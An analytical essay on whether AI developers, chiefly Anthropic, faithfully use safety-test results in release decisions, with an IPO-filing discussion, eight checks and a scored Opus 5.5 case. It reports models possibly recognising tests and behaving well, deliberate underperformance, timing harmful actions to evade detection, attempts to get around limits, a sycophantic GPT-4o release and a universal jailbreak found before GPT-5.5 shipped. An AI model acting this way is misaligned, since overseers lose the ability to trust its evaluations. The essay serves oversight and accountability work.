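In the September draft of its IPO filing, Anthropic wrote that models' potential awareness of its evaluations is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Anthropic also called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier, since new models drive its revenue. This dependence on frequent releases, which the company disclosed to investors, is relevant context for close judgements about thresholds in its system cards.

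US law holds companies to a stricter standard for a prospectus than for a blog post. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated an important fact or left out one that readers needed. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't use that defence. The statutory protection that companies usually have for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings.

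This liability encourages companies to warn about everything. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida and says sprawling lists of risks are common. A general warning that tests may miss something is therefore weak evidence about any one model. Anthropic also warned that somebody might inadvertently disable a safeguard. This had already happened, and its August Risk Report had disclosed the resulting eleven-month gap in its biological filters.

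Specific statements of fact are better evidence, because a buyer could prove them false. The clearest example is Anthropic's statement of 10 November that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Without the share offering, the public might not have learned this until the next Risk Report. Amodei's account of the Mythos delay is plausible, but he gave it in a reply to Nathan Calvin, which Zvi reproduces, and not in a document that carries section 11 liability. He wrote that Anthropic had models of that class in February but held back general release until June, and that it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

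The prospectus also describes who controls the company, which matters if its leaders disagree over a release. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders collectively hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect most of the directors, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust's formal role in approving some risky decisions may therefore be less secure than the Responsible Scaling Policy suggests.

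Investors could not have used the filing to predict that Anthropic would slow down by itself, as it did five weeks later. Zvi read the filing as a sign that the company would accept embedded evaluators whatever other companies did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

### Timing, access, independence and compulsion

Evidence that is available early enough to affect a release usually depends on the developer's consent. Authorities and courts can demand documents, but they tend to get involved after the model has been released.

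| Source | When the evidence appears | Access to the decision | Independence | Legal compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testers | Around the release, often after a short test | Little; they mostly see the model | Varies with payment and publication rights | Usually none |
| Embedded evaluators | Weeks or months after the work | Potentially good, within the agreed scope | Stronger for METR than for Accenture | None under the voluntary accord |
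| Employees | At any time | Good for those involved | They know the company well but depend on it for pay | None to speak; some legal protection if they do |
| Authorities | Usually months or years later | Good, if they ask for the right documents | Independent of the company, but open to political pressure | Strong for subpoenas |
| Courts | Often years later | Documents and sworn testimony relevant to the claims | High for the judge; each side selects its evidence | Strong |
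| Prospectus | When the company sells shares | Full knowledge, but the company selects what to include | None | Disclosure duties, with liability to buyers |

Having METR researchers at Anthropic could partly close this gap, because they may be in the building when executives decide on a release and can publish without the company's approval. But they can't compel anyone to show them a memo, and Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement.

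## How to test whether the evidence was used faithfully

A developer uses a test result faithfully if a materially different result would have changed its decision, for the reasons it gave. Outsiders can't rerun the decision, but they can check eight things that are usually true when a result mattered. Each check needs a particular record. Most of those records stay inside the company, so readers will often have to conclude that outsiders can't tell whether the result mattered, though they will still learn which document to ask for.

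### Eight tests and their records

| Test | Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Did the threshold and the result exist before the decision? | Dated threshold, test report and approval |
| Identity | Did the developer release the snapshot and safeguards it tested? | Snapshot names for test and release, with later changes |
| Completeness | Did the developer report unfavourable results too? | List of planned tests, written before testing began |
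| Traceability | Can somebody follow a published figure back to the logs? | Run logs and scoring rules, open at least to an independent party |
| Consistency | Did similar results lead to similar treatment of other models? | Findings and safeguards for several models under one rule |
| Sensitivity | Would another result have changed the decision? | Statement, written before the test, of what each result would lead to |
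| Dissent | Did the decision-makers see objections and answer them? | Recommendation, objections and replies |
| Revision | Did the developer reconsider when new evidence arrived? | Dated amendments that keep the old wording |

A reader should mark a test as met only if a public record shows that the condition held, and as failed only if a record shows that it didn't. If no record shows either, the test is undecidable.

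To check the order of events, a reader needs the threshold's wording as well as its date. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026 and published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 two days later. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, points out that the company's policy describes the change as a revision, while the card describes it as a clarification. Someone who read only the card could have assumed that the old and new thresholds meant the same thing.

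Checking that the tested system matches the released one means checking the safeguards as well as the model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this for the launch configuration. The institute couldn't properly verify that configuration, so its result applies only to safeguards that were changed before release.

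A single figure can also combine results from several snapshots of a model. Zvi quotes Anthropic's check for whether Claude Opus 4.6 refused or deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous capabilities. Staff drew 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included the final snapshot and two partially trained ones. If 250 came from the final snapshot, including all five that showed a problem, the overall problem rate would be 0.5%, but the rate for the model customers use would be 2%.

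Readers can't easily tell whether a report is complete, because they can't see the tests a developer left out. A discussion of limitations helps only a little. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 reports they scored discussed limitations, but only eight did so comprehensively.

Tracing a figure to its source can change how it should be read. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The figure came partly from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

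Consistency is harder to judge when a developer clears one model by comparing it with another. Anthropic concluded in May that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the company's most capable model, and it made the same kind of comparison for Claude Sonnet 5 in June. Such comparisons are sensible and save work, but any mistake in the assessment of the stronger model carries over to them. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relied partly on its judgement that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. Three weeks later it rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", one step worse. A reader should check whether Anthropic reconsidered the findings that depended on the earlier judgement.

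Dated corrections make revisions easier to check. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic promised reports on "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, but on 10 February it narrowed this to all such "frontier models". It said the new wording matched its original commitment, which readers can check against the older card. In the Opus 4.8 card, it corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget", which matters for judging how hard the testers tried.

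### Stating sensitivity exactly

Let R be the set of results that testers considered plausible before they ran the test. Let k stand for everything else the decision-makers knew, and D(r, k) for the decision they would have made after result r. Then:

the test had influence if D(r₁, k) ≠ D(r₂, k) for some r₁ and r₂ in R

the test had no influence if D(r, k) is the same for every r in R

If every plausible result leads to the same decision, the evaluation had no influence, however well the testers ran it.

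Suppose the developer of the invented network model expected it to solve between 5 and 20 of the 40 tasks. The developer would release the model whatever the result, but would add a rule closing accounts after one blocked request if the model solved 10 or more. The test therefore influenced the rule but not the decision to release the model, so a reader has to specify which decision the test might have changed.

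The definition also depends on which results were plausible. The developer could promise to withhold the model if it solved all 40 tasks, but if nobody expected more than 20, the promise costs nothing. One remedy is to count only results that the testers gave at least a 5% chance beforehand. They can also estimate how much influence a test has:

influence = probability that D(r, k) ≠ D₀

D₀ is the decision the developer would have made without the test. If the developer would have applied the account rule by default and estimated a 30% chance of a score of nine or fewer, the test had a 30% chance of changing the decision.

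Scoring rules need the same check, because they can change a result as much as the treatment of cheating changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a different scoring rule would change the decision, the developer should explain why it chose the one it used.

Evidence can change a decision and still be used unfaithfully, if the stated reason for the decision isn't the real one. For example, executives might withhold a model after a bad score because they fear the headlines, but tell the public that they feared an attack.

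It can be reasonable for an evaluation result to have no influence on a release decision. Anthropic wrote its sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 to a stricter standard so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what the model could do. A developer that applies the safeguards regardless of the score is being careful, but it shouldn't cite the score as its reason.

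### What a pass is worth

A pass should lower a reader's estimate of the danger, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. In this invented example, the chance that a new model is dangerous is 20% before the test. A safe model passes 95% of the time, and a dangerous one passes with probability q. After a pass:

P(dangerous | pass) = 0.20q / (0.20q + 0.80 × 0.95)

If q is 30%, the result is 0.06 / 0.82, or about 7%. But a dangerous model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well, or poor elicitation may hide what it can do. If either raises q to 80%, the result is 0.16 / 0.92, or about 17%.

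Suppose the developer will release the model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 10%:

| | Dangerous model passes 30% of the time | Dangerous model passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger after a pass | 7% | 17% |
| Decision after a pass | Release | Withhold |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 78% | 50% |
| Decision after a fail | Withhold | Withhold |

The same pass supports opposite decisions, and the score itself can't show which is right. The two decisions meet where q is about 42%.

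With the weaker test, a developer that keeps to its limit should withhold the model whether it passes or fails, so the result doesn't affect the decision. If the developer releases the model after a pass, it has either treated the test as better than it is or ignored the limit.

The starting estimate matters just as much. Someone who starts at 40% and trusts the better test also ends at about 17% after a pass, so two honest people can disagree about a release even if they agree about the test.

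Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions well enough to avoid detection. According to Zvi, weak elicitation undermined Anthropic's confidence in the model's pass, and the company had no alternative test. He would assume that future models have this ability.

Real values of q are rarely available. A developer could estimate one by training a model to misbehave and counting how often it passes. Anthropic may have some relevant figures, because its August Risk Report draws on experience with adversarial training processes. But a model deliberately trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that learned to misbehave by accident.

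Two of the six reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* tried a related method, considering whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the developer's claim were true than if it were false. The exercise made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they didn't find its outputs directly useful. Invented probabilities are also best used as an exercise, to find the assumption on which a decision depends.

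### The release of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, ten days after its chief executive called for a slower pace of development. In the system card's executive summary, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold, for known weapons, but not CB-2, for novel weapons. It found no sustained doubling of the pace of development caused by AI, and rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low".

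These marks are based on that summary, the release announcement, METR's account of its own tests, and what became public afterwards. Details in the body of the card could still settle the question of identity or fill other gaps.

| Test | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order: thresholds | Met | Anthropic last revised its policy on 8 July |
| Order: results | Undecidable | The summary gives no date for the approval |
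| Identity | Undecidable | The summary doesn't match scores to a released snapshot |
| Completeness: bad results included | Met | Anthropic reports several |
| Completeness: nothing important missing | Undecidable | There is no list of planned tests to compare |
| Traceability | Undecidable | The finding on automated research relies on internal measures |
| Consistency | Met | The model got the same biological safeguards as similar ones |
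| Sensitivity: CB-1 finding | Failed | No plausible score would have changed it |
| Sensitivity: cyber safeguards | Met, by Anthropic's account | Anthropic gives the model's ability as its reason for a wider margin |
| Sensitivity: the release itself | Undecidable | The summary states no result that would have stopped it |
| Dissent | Undecidable | The summary contains no advice or objections |
| Revision | Undecidable | Anthropic's view of its own pace changed later, on an unknown date |

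Anthropic probably had time to act on at least one outside result before the release. METR (2026) tested the model over 10 business days, so if it finished before the release, it must have had access by about 8 September. But neither summary gives the date when METR reported its results or the date when Anthropic's executives approved the release.

Matching the tested model to the released one is complicated because Anthropic tested some configurations that customers don't get. It tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, and tested a variant with reduced safety training on influence campaigns. Both choices help reveal what the model can do. But most of customers' cybersecurity tasks go to the older Opus 4.8 instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The scores therefore don't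 describe what customers will experience on those tasks.

Anthropic did include unfavourable results. Without the product safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. In longer conversations, it did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is more positive, reporting the best scores of any model on the company's automated audit of behaviour. The two accounts are compatible because the tests measure different things, but someone who read only the announcement would miss the low refusal rate.

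The evidence on automated research may have been incomplete. Zvi reports that the Opus 5.5 card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 later gave 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 in November by adding data from unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that one of those, Model 2, had finished training in July. Another finished in August or September. At least one could therefore have contributed data before Opus 5.5 came out. Anthropic doesn't say in the summary whether it counted the unreleased models.

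Even METR's larger dataset left it unclear whether the threshold had been met, because its 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 and the threshold requires a doubling. Anthropic's September finding was therefore defensible, but readers would need to know which models it covered to judge how strong it was.

Anthropic also writes that external testing was "consistent with" its finding. METR explained that its work collected evidence about AI research and was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. METR drafted the summary for the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The outside evidence gives the finding some support, but less than a quick reading might suggest.

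METR's much deeper study at Anthropic was under way when Opus 5.5 came out, but its conclusions appeared 44 days later. METR saw internal data, so an independent party has now traced part of the evidence on acceleration, though the redactions prevent the public from doing the same.

The biology decision for Opus 5.5 looks consistent. Anthropic found that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The decision for Opus 5 is less clearly consistent. Zvi wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that the model looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology, and questioned why Fable needed stronger biological filters if Opus 5 did not. Anthropic had explained that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks. The safeguards therefore depended partly on judgement about such weaknesses, and no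 one could have predicted them from scores alone.

The CB-1 finding fails the sensitivity test because a model about as strong as Mythos 5.1 could not plausibly have scored low enough to be treated differently. The failure is harmless if the safeguards work, but the CB-1 tests can't count as a reason for the release.

The case for sensitivity is strongest for the cyber safeguards. Anthropic writes that, "given Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities", it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms. With that margin, the filters will block some honest users. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic would have chosen a narrower margin for a weaker model.

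For misalignment, Anthropic kept the rating from its August Risk Report, which covered the models of 15 July. Testing of Opus 5.5 added some favourable evidence. In one test the model tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic called every attempt low in severity. How reassuring this is depends on how often a misaligned model would do equally well in the test, and the summary doesn't estimate this. It also doesn't describe a result that would have raised the rating.

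The mark for revision depends on what Anthropic expected in September. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold for automated research covers progress that the company observes or expects. In the September summary, Anthropic reported what its measures showed, but not what it expected. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner found that on 10 November it told them it had met the threshold, partly on the basis of models it expected to build. The summary was sound when Anthropic published it if the company's expectations changed only after the release of Opus 5.5, but if it already expected such progress in September, the summary omitted the expected progress that the threshold also covers. The report that Sam McCandlish promised in November could settle this by giving the date of the change.

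Seven of the twelve marks cannot be decided from the existing records. Three more records would settle three of those seven: a dated approval, a list of the snapshots behind each score, and a statement of what would have stopped the release.

### When judgement overrides a score

A developer can override a score and still use the evidence faithfully. The test may be saturated, the model may have seen the answers, or an expert may notice a weakness that the tasks don't cover. The override should be based on evidence, and the developer should give a reason that somebody else can check.

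One way to test a developer's reason is to apply it to other cases. If a developer dismisses a high biology score because the model plans badly, it should also give less weight to a low score when a model plans well. If the developer applies the reason only when it supports a release, the reason is probably an excuse.

Over several releases, readers can count which way the overrides go. Suppose that a developer overrides six scores and all six decisions favour release. If either direction were equally likely each time, the chance of this would be:

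(1/2)⁶ ≈ 1.6%

If most overrides favoured release, that would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove bias. Developers often set indicator levels low on purpose so that they examine a model more closely when it passes one. Most overrides will then favour release even if everyone is honest. The count is stronger evidence of bias for tests where the developer set the level at its best estimate of where the danger begins.

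Judgement is also harder to check when no good test remains. Writing about Opus 5, Zvi complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were fully saturated and that the company was relying on "vibes". In such cases, a developer can ask several experts to write down their views separately before they discuss the decision. These notes would at least show whether the company reported the range of opinion fairly.

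### Reasons written afterwards

People often act on a reason before they write it down, so an account written after the release can be accurate. But like a late system card, it is weaker evidence than one written beforehand.

A reader can first check whether the reason given for a decision uses only information that existed when the decision was made. For example, the months of trouble-free public use that METR cited for Opus 4.6 can't have been Anthropic's reason for releasing it, since that use came after the release.

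Records that weren't written to explain a decision are often better evidence of why it was made than the developer's explanation. Suppose a developer claims that it introduced an account rule because its model solved 12 tasks in a test. Its software history should show that the rule was added after the test. If engineers had finished the rule a month earlier, the claim is probably false. Executives may still have been ready to drop the rule if the score was low, and an email from before the test could show this.

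An account also deserves more trust when it embarrasses the company that wrote it. OpenAI admitted that it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and a company has little reason to invent such a story. An account that makes the company look careful needs more support from other records.

### Records shaped by lawyers

Companies have good reason to let lawyers edit what they publish, because false statements about catastrophic risk can bring penalties in three states and false statements to investors can bring lawsuits. Lawyers tend to prefer wording that remains true under several interpretations, so the published text may be accurate and still tell readers little.

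The Opus 5.5 summary contains phrases of this kind. Anthropic writes that it will "treat" the model as having CB-1 abilities, which doesn't commit it to the view that the model has them. It also says it sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive cyber abilities, which would be strong evidence after a long search but almost none after a short one. A reader should assume each phrase makes the weakest claim its wording allows, then look for tests that would justify a stronger reading.

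It also helps to compare documents that a company wrote for different readers, because a company has a motive to stress safety in a system card and to disclose risks in a prospectus. When the two differ, as Anthropic's statements about its models and its overall progress did in November, the reader can look for a reading that makes both true, then check what each document left out.

Lawyers can also affect which records exist. They may advise staff to discuss a difficult result by phone, or to seek legal advice in a memo to the company's lawyers, because US courts usually protect such memos from disclosure. Lawyers may suggest this even when no one is trying to hide a bad decision.

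For this reason, a missing memo proves little. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a company did or didn't use a result faithfully. If companies that use results faithfully publish a decision memo 5% of the time and the others never do, the lack of a memo lowers the chance of faithful use only slightly:

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%

If faithful companies normally published such memos, say 80% of the time, the same silence would lower it to about 17%.
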